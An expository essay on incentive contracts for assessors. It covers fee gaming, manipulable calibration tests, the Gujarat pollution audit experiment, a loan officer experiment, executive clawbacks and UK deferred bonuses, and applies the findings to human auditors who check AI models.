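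In the journal version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop managers from gaming their fees unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling*, are more hopeful about contracts. They study managers who may have real skill but take hidden risks to look better for a while, and propose long-term contracts whose payment dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance. Hidden gambles are harder to deter in Foster and Young's model, where they cost nothing, than in Makarov and Plantin's, where they lose money on average.

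### What carries over to auditors

If an auditor passes every model without testing it, and those models fail at a rate of 1 percent a year, the auditor has a 95 percent chance of finishing a five-year deferral with a clean record (0.99⁵ = 0.951). If $400,000 of its pay is withheld, it can expect to receive about $380,000 of that.

A customer would also learn very little from the clean record. Suppose that the customer starts out thinking the auditor is as likely to be careless as careful, and that models passed by a careful auditor never fail. After five clean years, the probability that the auditor is careless falls only from 50 to 48.7 percent. It would take almost 300 clean years to fall to 5 percent. An auditor with many clients could build up evidence faster, since 60 models observed for five years each add up to 300 model-years. But this works only if the models fail independently,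 and models with similar training and safeguards may well share faults.

Foster and Young's theorem applies to people who trade, so it does not prove any of this for auditors. A mimic, meaning a fund manager who fakes skill, creates tail risk by selling options, chooses how much of it to take and earns a share of the false profits. An auditor has no such market and cannot turn extra risk into a higher fee. It gains what it saves by skipping work, and its chance of getting caught depends on how often the models it passes fail visibly. This can make carelessness safer for an auditor than mimicry is for a fund manager. To fake an extra 10 percent a year, a fund manager has to accept about a 9 percent risk of collapse each year, but an auditor of models that rarely fail may face a risk of getting caught that is far below 1 percent.

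The result about escrow does not carry over either, which helps the case for outcome-contingent pay. It depends on skilled fund managers giving up unusually high returns on the money they deposit. Skill at finding dangerous capabilities does not make an auditor better at investing its savings, so locking up a deposit costs careful and careless auditors about the same. Careless auditors are more likely to lose the deposit, so a large enough one could separate the two groups, provided careful auditors can afford it.

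Auditors can still improve their records without testing more thoroughly. They can choose cautious clients, avoid powerful models and word their conclusions so narrowly that no failure contradicts them. A customer who looks only at the record would mistake these choices for skill. Foster and Young suggest that fund managers disclose their methods and verifiable information about risk, and similar disclosure by auditors would work against most of these tricks. An auditor could show an outside reviewer its test plans, its logs, the faults it found, its client list and the jobs it declined. A mimic would find these much harder to fake than five years without a failure.

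### Forecasters who pass without knowledge

Forecasters who answer many questions have richer records than auditors waiting for a rare failure. A common check on such a record is calibration, which requires that events happen about as often as forecast, so that those given a 10 percent probability happen about 10 percent of the time. Calibration is a weak test because a forecaster can pass it without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If one question in ten resolves "yes", a forecaster who answers 10 percent to every question is perfectly calibrated.

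That forecaster has to know the overall rate, but calibration doesn't require even that. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a 1998 result by Rakesh Vohra and Dean Foster, a co-author of the hedge fund papers. They showed that a forecaster who knows nothing can choose probabilities partly at random and eventually be calibrated, whatever happens.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, shows that better tests of this general type have the same weakness. The forecaster announces a probability each period, and the tester later compares the announcements with the outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. As long as the test rarely fails someone who announces the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with high probability on any sequence of outcomes.

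The proof treats the test as a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the outcomes and wants the forecaster to fail. A forecaster who knew the odds the opponent was using could pass by announcing them, because the test rarely rejects true odds. So for every way of choosing outcomes, there is a forecast that passes. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then implies that there is one way of randomising the forecasts that passes with high probability against every sequence of outcomes. Shmaya extends the result to practically any test that uses only the announced probabilities and the outcomes, even over an unlimited number of periods.

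Olszewski and Sandroni also describe the problem as a contract. A tester offers a reward for a theory of how events will unfold and sets a larger penalty if the test later rejects it. Suppose the reward is $100,000, the penalty is $1 million and the test wrongly rejects a true expert 2 percent of the time. The expert expects to gain $80,000. But if an ignorant forecaster can also keep the risk of rejection down to 2 percent, that forecaster expects the same gain. Raising the penalty to $5 million reduces the expected gain to zero for both, and, as with the fund managers' escrow, no penalty deters the ignorant forecaster while still attracting the expert.

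These results apply only to pass-or-fail tests that the forecaster knows in advance. An ignorant forecaster who passes may still give probabilities far from the true ones, and a proper scoring rule, which pays more for greater accuracy, still gives the informed forecaster more on average. The proofs show that a randomising method for passing exists, but it may be very hard to work out in practice. Even so, the results show that a certificate of good calibration is not enough to justify a large payment.

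### Rival forecasters and stated theories

Comparing forecasters with one another is more informative than testing each alone. A customer can score each forecaster by multiplying the probabilities that forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred. If five events all occur, a forecaster who gave each one 90 percent scores 0.59, and one who gave each 50 percent scores 0.03, about 19 times less. If one forecaster announces the true probabilities, the expected ratio of any rival's score to that forecaster's is at most 1, whatever the rival does. The rival's score therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times that forecaster's.

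The comparison works only if at least one forecaster is informed and events occur. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI disaster at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 0.1 percent. Five years without a disaster are only 1.05 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. Such a record is also the most likely result if the true risk is 1 percent.

Customers can also ask for more than a probability. Olszewski and Sandroni show in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (2008) that if a test is to be one an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, it must use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. Their 2009 test requires the forecaster's whole theory in advance, including the probabilities it would give after sequences of events that never occur. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance of an AI disaster before 2040 might have to state what that figure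 would become if a developer lost control of a model in 2028, or if no serious incident had occurred by 2032.

Olszewski and Sandroni note that for every way of producing theories at random, some sequences of outcomes would expose the forecaster under their test, but those sequences need not be likely. An ignorant forecaster can still arrange to do well under every explanation of the data in any given finite list. The test also uses infinitely long sequences, although Olszewski and Sandroni show how to adapt it to finite ones.

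A tester who can rule out some theories in advance has an easier task. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) constructs a test that uses only the announced forecasts and the outcomes, and that an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate. It works when the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability, as with repeated draws from an urn of unknown composition. That assumption might suit a stable stream of similar incidents, but it describes AI risk poorly because the systems and their safeguards change every few months.

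### Does skin in the game solve the problem?

Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that anyone whose actions could harm others should be exposed to some of the damage. Like Foster and Young, they start from the observation that people who share in the gains but not the losses can hide risk in rare events and look successful until one occurs. Their favourite remedy comes from Hammurabi's code, which almost 3,800 years ago prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner, though they accept financial penalties as a substitute.

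Taleb and Sandis expect this exposure to work in two ways: it discourages people from hiding risks, and it removes those who are bad at judging them. The models above give some support to the claim about incentives. In Bova and colleagues' appendix, a penalty on auditors who fail to prevent a disaster eliminates careless auditing at all but the lowest risks. They warn, however, that careful auditors would leave the market if they too were often fined. Taleb and Sandis describe exposure as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

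The filter is less convincing for auditors. Dangerous drivers take risks every day, so their bad driving eventually shows up in their records. If careless auditors each have one client, whose model has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, half of them will still have clean records after 69 years. With 20 clients each and independent failures, the filter would remove half of them in about three and a half years. But if the models that careful auditors checked failed a quarter as often, it would also remove about 5 percent of careful auditors every year. And the filter acts only after a failure, so it offers little protection if that failure is a catastrophe.

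Exposure to losses also doesn't correct an auditor that is sincerely mistaken. Taleb and Sandis acknowledge that overconfident chief executives sometimes invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. An auditor that is sure of its methods might likewise accept a large penalty clause without testing any harder, so its willingness to accept the clause doesn't prove its skill.

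Taleb and Sandis recommend ignoring forecasters' opinions and looking at their investments. This would expose forecasters who do not believe their own predictions, but a portfolio can conceal rare risks just as a fund's returns can. Taleb and co-authors make a similar point in *The Probability Conflation* (2023). The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues had challenged them to publish the results of their own strategies for hedging against extreme events. Taleb's group replied that trading records are not like points in a soccer game, particularly when those records can hide tail risks.

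The comparison with Hammurabi's builder fits AI developers better than it fits their auditors. Taleb and Sandis observe that builders can fool inspectors because they know where the cheap materials went. An AI auditor is in the inspector's position. Putting some of the auditor's money at risk gives it a reason to look harder, but the developer still knows more about the system and decides what the auditor may see.

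## Experiments on paying assessors for accuracy

In the contract models, motivating an auditor costs far less when pay depends on an early second test than when it depends on a rare disaster. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tried such tests on auditors who measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and how closely their work was checked.

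### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A 1996 court order requires Gujarat's more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator. Normally the factory picks the auditor and pays the fee. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), too little to cover proper sampling at most plants, so auditors probably reported some readings they never took.

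Independent measurements at plants under this system showed that the audits were unreliable. For airborne dust, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the independent readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings.

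The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.
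- In the second year only, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some dishonesty remained, since 39 percent of the auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-check readings. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the job rather than from better auditors.

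About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if audited honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the excess was under half the limit. AI developers face no comparable threat under the voluntary White House accord, so honest audits alone might change their behaviour less.

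### How much the accuracy pay contributed

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The only clue to the effect of accuracy pay is that it began a year after the other changes. When it began, at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. The other changes had raised them by about 0.22 standard deviations at the start of the first year.

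The jump suggests that accuracy pay had an effect, but other things also changed that January. The researchers had explained the formula by showing auditors how it applied to their first-year readings, and this feedback alone may have made them more careful. The number of audit firms in the new system rose from 18 to 27. Reported pollution also fell gradually during both years, so auditors may have started each year strict and relaxed later. Because the researchers made no back-checks in the comparison group during the first year, they could measure the jump only in what auditors reported, not in how accurate the reports were.

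The sums also suggest that accuracy pay was only part of the explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the samples properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than inventing the readings. The gap between the highest and lowest fees was only 17,500 rupees, or about $350. An auditor interested only in that year's profit would have made more by inventing every reading and accepting the lowest fee. The auditors who did the work may have feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence, either of which could happen from the first year. Or they may have preferred honest work once it no longer meant losing clients.

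The Gujarat scheme used a small number of back-checks to determine an auditor's fee for all its audits, so an auditor who invented readings everywhere would very probably be paid less for every audit. In the earlier example, the auditor could lose money only on the job someone retested, so retesting only some systems raised the required stake. The Gujarat rule could work for an AI auditor with several clients, but not for one with a single client.

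### What a back-check can settle

Gujarat's back-checks were convincing because the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same procedures. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proved little, but an auditor's score averaged nine pollutants. (It averaged them crudely. Too high a reading for one pollutant could cancel too low a reading for another.)

Two competent teams testing the same AI model may get different results because they try different attacks. If a back-check gets past a safeguard that the first team called adequate, the fault is real, although a careful team might also have missed it. If the back-check finds nothing, the safeguard may still be inadequate, because both teams may have overlooked the same fault. Back-checks are more reliable for finding out whether the auditor did the work at all. Auditors not doing the work was probably a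 large part of the problem in Gujarat, and an inspector with access to an AI auditor's logs could see whether it had run the tests it described.

The Gujarat back-checkers also had little reason to protect the auditors. Their colleges held licences for a different class of plants and never competed with the auditors for jobs. AI assessors mostly depend on the same few developers, so an independent back-checker would be harder to find. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat, back-checkers and auditors might have begun to collude if the scheme had run longer.

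### Loan officers judging old loans

Another way to learn the truth quickly is to use cases whose outcomes are already known. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, asked 206 Indian loan officers to judge real applications for small-business loans. Half of the officers had at least ten years' experience. A large lender had already processed the applications and knew which borrowers had defaulted. The officers saw only what the lender had known when it made its decision. Each session contained six applications: four from borrowers who repaid, one from a borrower who defaulted and one that the lender had turned down.

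The researchers randomly assigned the officers to different pay schemes. The table shows what the three main schemes paid, in rupees per decision, and the average results when the researchers paid immediately.

| Scheme | Approved, then repaid | Approved, then defaulted | Declined | Share of all loans approved | Share of defaulting loans declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives | 20 | 0 | 10 | 72% | 28% |
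| Strong incentives | 50 | −100 | 0 | 69% | 39% |
| Bonus for approving | 20 | 20 | 0 | 84% | 19% |

Under strong incentives, an officer could earn up to about 200 rupees ($4.50) for an hour's work, compared with a typical officer's wage of 125 rupees an hour.

Strong incentives change the standard for approval as well as the reward for care. Suppose an officer cares only about the money and thinks a loan will default with probability q. Under weak incentives, the officer should approve the loan if the default risk is below one half, since 20(1 − q) is then more than 10. Under strong incentives, the risk has to be below one third, so that 50(1 − q) is more than 100q. Officers might therefore decline more bad loans simply because they have become stricter.

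But officers under strong incentives also worked harder. They read about 0.4 more sections of each file, up from an average of about five, and when the researchers charged for sections, these officers spent more. They approved good loans about as often as before. Their approval rate for loans that later defaulted fell by 11 percentage points in one analysis and by 6 in another, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. The lender would have earned $149 to $176 more on each approved loan, with a median loan of about $6,400. Still, 64 percent of decisions were correct under both schemes. Officers under strong incentives declined more of the bad loans but, in the simple averages, also a few more of the good ones.

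The bonus for approving is verdict-contingent pay, and it raised approvals by about 8 percentage points. Officers who could earn it also tended to rate applicants as safer, even though the ratings did not affect their pay. This second effect disappears when Cole and colleagues account for differences between individual officers and loans. Even with the bonus, officers turned down 16 percent of applications, though approving everything would have paid them the most, evidently because they cared about their reputation or took pride in their work.

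The officers also differed widely in effort. One at the 75th percentile read about 45 percent more sections than one at the 25th, while Cole and colleagues attribute a 23 percent increase to strong incentives. Choosing conscientious assessors may therefore matter at least as much as paying them well for accuracy.

A regulator could borrow the method by asking AI auditors to examine older models whose faults are now known, and paying them immediately for what they find. But the auditors might already have read about those faults, and success with old models may not predict success with newer, more capable ones.

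### What a three-month delay did

In some sessions the researchers paid the officers 90 days later instead of immediately. Cole and colleagues estimate that this delay reduced effort by 5 to 14 percent, enough to cancel the whole benefit of strong incentives. With immediate payment, officers under strong incentives read between 0.25 and 0.35 more sections per file than officers under weak ones. With delayed payment, they read no more, and by one estimate slightly fewer. The loans they approved also looked less profitable, but that difference could be due to chance.

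This effect is much bigger than the earlier calculations on deferral suggest. For someone who discounts future money at 12 percent a year, a payment due in 90 days is worth only about 3 percent less than one today. The officers may have doubted that the money would come, or cared little about a few dollars three months away. An audit firm with a written contract and $400,000 in escrow would presumably take its delayed pay more seriously. But the firm could lose much of the benefit if it passes the delay on to its staff through their bonuses and they respond to it as the loan officers did.

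The bonus for approving loans led to less profitable loans when the researchers paid it immediately. Paying it later appeared to reduce the damage, although the evidence for this is weak. A long delay seems to weaken bad incentives as well as good ones.

Cole and colleagues also tried something close to a clawback. They gave some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, and those under strong incentives could lose all of it by making bad decisions. The officers given this money appeared to work slightly harder, but the difference could be due to chance, and the effect on profits was small. The test probably understates the effect of a serious clawback, since officers could lose at most about $4.50 and their careers were not at risk.

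### Malus in the laboratory

*How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory test of malus that three Bank of England researchers ran with a colleague from the London School of Economics. Participants played investment managers who chose between safer and riskier assets for small cash bonuses. One group earned a bonus in proportion to its returns, another had the same bonus with a cap, and a third, under malus, lost the bonus if the project failed in the following period. Participants learned during the game whether they had kept the bonus, rather than waiting years.

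Participants who faced malus chose high-risk assets less often than those with the plain proportional bonus, and they didn't work less. In a task where correct sums unlocked further investment options, 7 percent of the malus group attempted no sums, compared with 9 percent under the proportional bonus and almost 20 percent under the cap. But when the researchers paid bonuses only to people who reached a high performance target, all groups took more risk and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

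In a follow-up with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane made bonuses depend on how well each person did relative to others. This also encouraged risk-taking and made malus much less effective. Participants took less risk when they could collect a bonus only if their whole team avoided a loss.

These experiments give only indirect evidence about auditors. The participants could choose a safer asset, whereas an auditor's main choice is how hard to look, and malus had no clear effect on effort. The result about targets probably applies better to auditors. An audit firm might agree to forfeit part of its fee after a failure while still paying its partners for bringing in new clients. The partners would still have much the same reason to please developers, so a customer would need to check both the contract and how the firm pays its people.

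### Executives with pay to lose

Someone must decide whether the condition for a clawback has been met, and the person who stands to lose money may influence that decision. Listed companies often recover executives' bonuses after a restatement, a correction of accounts already published. Pyzoha (2015), in *Why do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, tested whether finance executives resist restatements.

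The participants were 112 chief financial officers, controllers and treasurers of listed companies. According to the magazine CFO, each played the finance chief of an imaginary maker of medical machines. The company's auditor objected to an aggressive method of valuing the machines and proposed restating the previous year's accounts. The restatement would push earnings below analysts' forecasts and force the finance chief to repay the whole bonus for that year. Pyzoha varied how much of the finance chief's pay came from bonuses and how good the auditor was.

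When the auditor was lower-quality, executives with more bonus pay were about 40 percent less likely to agree to the correction than those with less. A better auditor reduced this resistance. Pyzoha had found a similar pattern among 60 executives in his dissertation, *The Effects of Executive Compensation and Auditor Industry Specialization* (2013), and attributed it to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Those executives were very unlikely to ask for the auditor's dismissal but highly likely to ask the audit firm's national office to step in.

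No one in these experiments lost real money, and no later event in the case proved either side right. All the executives faced a clawback, so the results show the effect of having more pay to lose, not the effect of adopting a clawback. Observational studies find that companies with clawbacks restate their accounts less often. This may be because their accounts are more accurate, but the experiments suggest it may also be because their executives fight harder against corrections.

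An AI auditor with $400,000 in escrow would have a similar reason to argue that a newly found fault was minor, arose after the audit or lay outside its scope. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model predicts the same reluctance to downgrade. If Pyzoha's result carries over, the auditor would resist an expert reviewer less than a weak one, which is a reason to pay for an expert to judge whether the trigger has been met.

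CPA Practice Advisor (2019) describes an experiment in *The Accounting Review* which found that penalties may increase effort but also tend to encourage people to exaggerate or falsify their results. The Gujarat scheme limited this risk because the colleges, not the auditors, took the readings that determined the fee. If an AI auditor were penalized for incidents that it had to report itself, it would have a reason not to report them.

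## Executive clawbacks and deferred bank bonuses

Participants in the experiments on clawbacks and malus could lose at most a small cash payment. Executives of American listed companies and senior UK bankers can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions, and regulators have required such contracts for years. Because these contracts were not assigned at random, their effects are harder to isolate than in an experiment, but their use still shows how companies and their staff behave when the sums are large.

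### From misconduct to no-fault recovery

Congress wrote the first federal clawback into section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company issued the false accounts. They must also repay any profits from selling the company's shares in that period.

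Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can enforce section 304, and it was slow to do so. It reached its first settlement with an individual in 2007, with William McGuire, a former head of the insurer UnitedHealth. In 2009 it sued Maynard Jenkins, who had run the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of any part in the company's fraud. Jenkins agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million.

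Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 dropped misconduct as a condition for clawbacks. The trigger is "an accounting restatement due to the material noncompliance of the issuer" (quoted in Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful?*). The section covers all current and former executive officers, with a three-year lookback period. Congress left the details to the SEC, which proposed a rule in 2015 and adopted it as Rule 10D-1 in October 2022. Listed companies had until December 2023 to put a clawback policy in place.

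The SEC's clawback rule covers more than 5,300 companies, according to BakerHostetler's *SEC Adopts Final Rule Requiring Recovery of Incentive-Based Compensation Awarded in Error*. Executives must repay even if they had nothing to do with the error, and the company may not insure them against the loss or reimburse them for it.

Under the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a company recovers the difference between what an executive received and what the executive would have received under the corrected accounts. If a chief executive's bonus is 1 percent of profit and the company corrects its reported profit from $100 million to $70 million, the executive must return $300,000 of the $1 million bonus. The executive keeps the rest, along with salary and any bonus for goals that do not depend on the accounts.

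Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022) quotes the SEC's reasoning that the company paid this money in error, no matter who caused the mistake. The rule is therefore closer to recovering an overpayment than to punishing anyone. This reasoning does not apply to an AI auditor with a fixed fee. If the auditor passes an unsafe model, no formula shows that it should have received $600,000 instead of $1 million, so the two sides have to negotiate in advance how much of the fee is at risk.

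### Fourteen recoveries in thirty months

Companies now tick a box on the cover of their annual report if the accounts correct an earlier error, and another if the correction required a recovery analysis, which is a review of whether any executive was overpaid. Olga Usvyatsky, who writes the newsletter Deep Quarry, counts the ticked boxes. The table combines her full-year figures from National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) with the early 2026 figures from Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026).

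| Period | Companies reporting a corrected error | Companies reporting a recovery analysis | Companies recovering pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 289 | 53 | 2 |
| 2025 | 235 | 90 | 8 |
| January to June 2026 | 142 | 57 | 4 |

That makes 14 recoveries against 666 reported corrections, or about 2 percent. A few more may follow, because four companies had not finished their analysis when they filed in the first half of 2026. The rule also applies only to pay that executives received from October 2023 onward, so many early corrections concerned years it did not cover.

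Companies often have a legitimate reason to recover nothing. Usvyatsky reviewed about 30 such explanations from 2024 filings. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2025) reports that in about 53 percent of them, the company said the error had not affected any figure used to set pay. Other companies had awarded no performance pay in the years concerned.

Other evidence suggests that companies apply the rule unevenly. In an early count described by Cooley PubCo (2024), some companies carried out an analysis, but many with similar mistakes did not. Of those that reported an analysis, 40 percent ticked the box and gave no details. Ervine is surprised that so many companies tick only the first box, because few situations should allow it. The share that report an analysis has risen from 18 percent in 2024 to about 40 percent in early 2026.

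One of the recoveries was at the department store chain Macy's, which had misclassified more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years. Macy's attributed the error to a single accounting employee, but its executives still had to return $600,000 in bonuses.

In May 2024 the SEC barred the audit firm BF Borgers, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors found errors that Borgers had missed, which probably inflated the number of corrections in 2024 and so accounts for part of the fall since then. In effect, they carried out a large, unplanned check of Borgers's work, and they found faults that company failures had not yet revealed.

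The duty to recover pay has not changed since 2022, though several panelists at an SEC roundtable in June 2025 described significant difficulties with the clawback requirements, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026). On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed a broad rewrite of its rules on pay disclosure. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) covers how companies report clawbacks but does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules to amend. The proposal would also cut the number of executives whose pay most companies must disclose from five or more to two. Under the timetable in Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), companies could not use the new disclosure rules before 2028 even if the SEC adopted them next year.

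### Errors that companies call minor

When a company finds an error in old accounts, its managers decide whether it is material, meaning that it would matter to an investor. If it is, the company withdraws the accounts and reissues them, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement. If the old error was small but correcting it now would distort the current year, the company revises the old figures in its next report. This "little r" restatement attracts much less attention.

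The share of restatements that companies classed as "little r" rose from about 35 percent in 2005 to nearly 76 percent in 2020, according to a 2022 statement by Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant. Errors may have become less serious as controls improved. But many companies also adopted clawbacks over this period that only a "Big R" restatement could trigger, which gave executives a growing reason to prefer the little r label. The trend is consistent with both explanations.

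The SEC dealt with this risk by applying clawbacks to restatements of both serious and small errors. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Compensation Clawbacks* reports that the SEC's economists advised that this would probably reduce managers' incentive to present a serious error as a small one. Latham & Watkins object that the SEC went beyond what Congress authorised, which was recovery only after "material noncompliance".

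The wider trigger still excludes errors small enough for a company to correct in the current year's figures without changing the old accounts. Mondaq's *New C&DIs Clarify Some Clawback Disclosure Questions* summarises SEC staff guidance confirming that a company need not tick either box for such a correction. Executives who want to avoid a recovery analysis now have a reason to argue that an error belongs in this category.

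### Companies that volunteered

Some companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily long before the SEC's rule took effect. *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that these companies restated their accounts less often afterwards. Their share prices also responded more strongly to earnings announcements, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Their auditors reported fewer serious weaknesses in internal controls, charged lower fees and finished sooner. *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (DeHaan, Hodge and Shevlin, 2013) compared adopters with similar companies that had no clawback, and found improvements in both the quality of reporting and investors' perception of it.

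These companies chose to adopt clawbacks, however, and well-run companies may have adopted them first. Covington's *SEC Proposes Rules on Clawback Policies* (2015) cites an SEC estimate that about 23 percent of companies that file with the SEC had disclosed a recovery policy at the time. Suppose that half of all companies are well run and restate 2 percent of the time, while the other half restate 10 percent of the time. If 80 percent of adopters are well run, adopters restate 3.6 percent of the time and non-adopters 6.7 percent. Clawbacks would then appear to cut restatements almost in half even if they had no effect.

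Comparing the same companies before and after adoption controls for lasting differences of this kind, but not for other changes made at the same time as the clawback. A board worried about its accounts might adopt a clawback, replace the finance chief and buy better software in the same year. If restatements then fell, a researcher could not tell which change caused the drop.

Fewer restatements could also mean that executives resist corrections more successfully, as Pyzoha's experiment suggested. The stronger share price reaction suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, unless investors were also mistaken.

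A newer study avoids part of the selection problem by looking at companies that the SEC's rule forced to adopt a clawback. Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger compared these companies with ones that already had a clawback, using data from 2019 to 2024. The newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their earnings sooner, according to Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025). Their share prices rose by 1 to 2 percent around the main SEC announcements. Schonberger cautions that errors often take years to surface, so the effect on the accounts themselves is still unknown.

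Audit fees fell after voluntary adoption in Chan and colleagues' study and rose after compulsory adoption in this one. These changes are weak evidence, because a fall and a rise can both be explained favourably. Auditors may charge less when a client's accounts are safer, and a worried client may buy more auditing. The hiring of accountants is more convincing, because companies would have little reason to pay for it just for appearances.

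### What executives did instead

Executives can make profits look better by changing the accounting, for example by recording a sale early or underestimating how many customers will fail to pay. They can also change the business itself, by cutting research and advertising or offering discounts that pull next year's sales into this one. A clawback punishes only the accounting changes, because a company that cuts its research budget reports the cut truthfully and has nothing to restate.

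Chan and colleagues studied the voluntary adopters again in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (2015). After adoption, companies manipulated earnings less through accounting but more through business decisions such as cutting research, and total manipulation did not fall. The shift was stronger in companies with good growth opportunities, which presumably have more to lose from such cuts. Profits and share prices improved at first, but the gains reversed after about three years.

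The same doubts about selection apply, though it is harder to see why better-run companies would start cutting useful spending just as they adopted a clawback. If the result is right, shareholders got more accurate accounts, but managers ran the companies worse.

Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, found that companies with clawbacks followed more cautious investment and financing policies and became less risky. Whether that is a benefit depends on the company. Shareholders with diversified portfolios may want managers to take risks that a manager who could lose a bonus would avoid.

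### Deferred bonuses in UK banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, UK regulators concluded that bonuses had rewarded bankers for short-term profits and ignored the losses that followed. Their rules cover material risk takers, the staff whose decisions can significantly affect a bank's risk. The rules make banks defer part of these employees' bonuses. A bank cannot reduce or recover salary when a failure comes to light, as the PRA and FCA's *CP16/24* (2024) explains. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, supervises the soundness of banks, and the FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, supervises their conduct.)

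The highest-paid senior managers used to have their bonuses deferred for at least seven years, and the bank could release nothing before the third year. Since 16 October 2025 the minimum has been four years for every material risk taker to whom deferral applies, and the first instalment can come after one year. The PRA and FCA (2025) describe the change as a cut "from eight to four years" because they include a further period of up to a year in which bankers could not sell shares they had received. The regulators also reduced the share of a bonus that banks must defer, to 40 percent of the first £660,000 and 60 percent of anything above that. Previously, the 60 percent rate applied to the whole of a large bonus.

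The table applies both sets of rules to a senior manager's £1 million bonus, assuming that the bank defers the minimum and pays it out in equal yearly instalments.

| Years after the award | Still deferred, old rules | Still deferred, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
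| 6 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 | £0 | £0 |

On average, each deferred pound used to be paid after five years and is now paid after two and a half. A manager who earns this bonus every year would once have had £3 million of unpaid bonuses at stake just after each new award, and would now have about £1.2 million.

The PRA supports the four-year period with an internal analysis of how long it takes to discover the bad results of a decision. *PS21/25* (2025) reports that 70 percent of adverse outcomes in recent years came to light within four years, but fewer than half within three, which is why the PRA rejected a request for a three-year minimum. Yet with equal instalments, three-quarters of the deferred money has been paid by the end of the third year, when more than half of the bad outcomes are still undiscovered. The 70 percent figure may also be too high, because an analysis of outcomes that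 have already come to light leaves out recent decisions whose consequences will take longest to appear.

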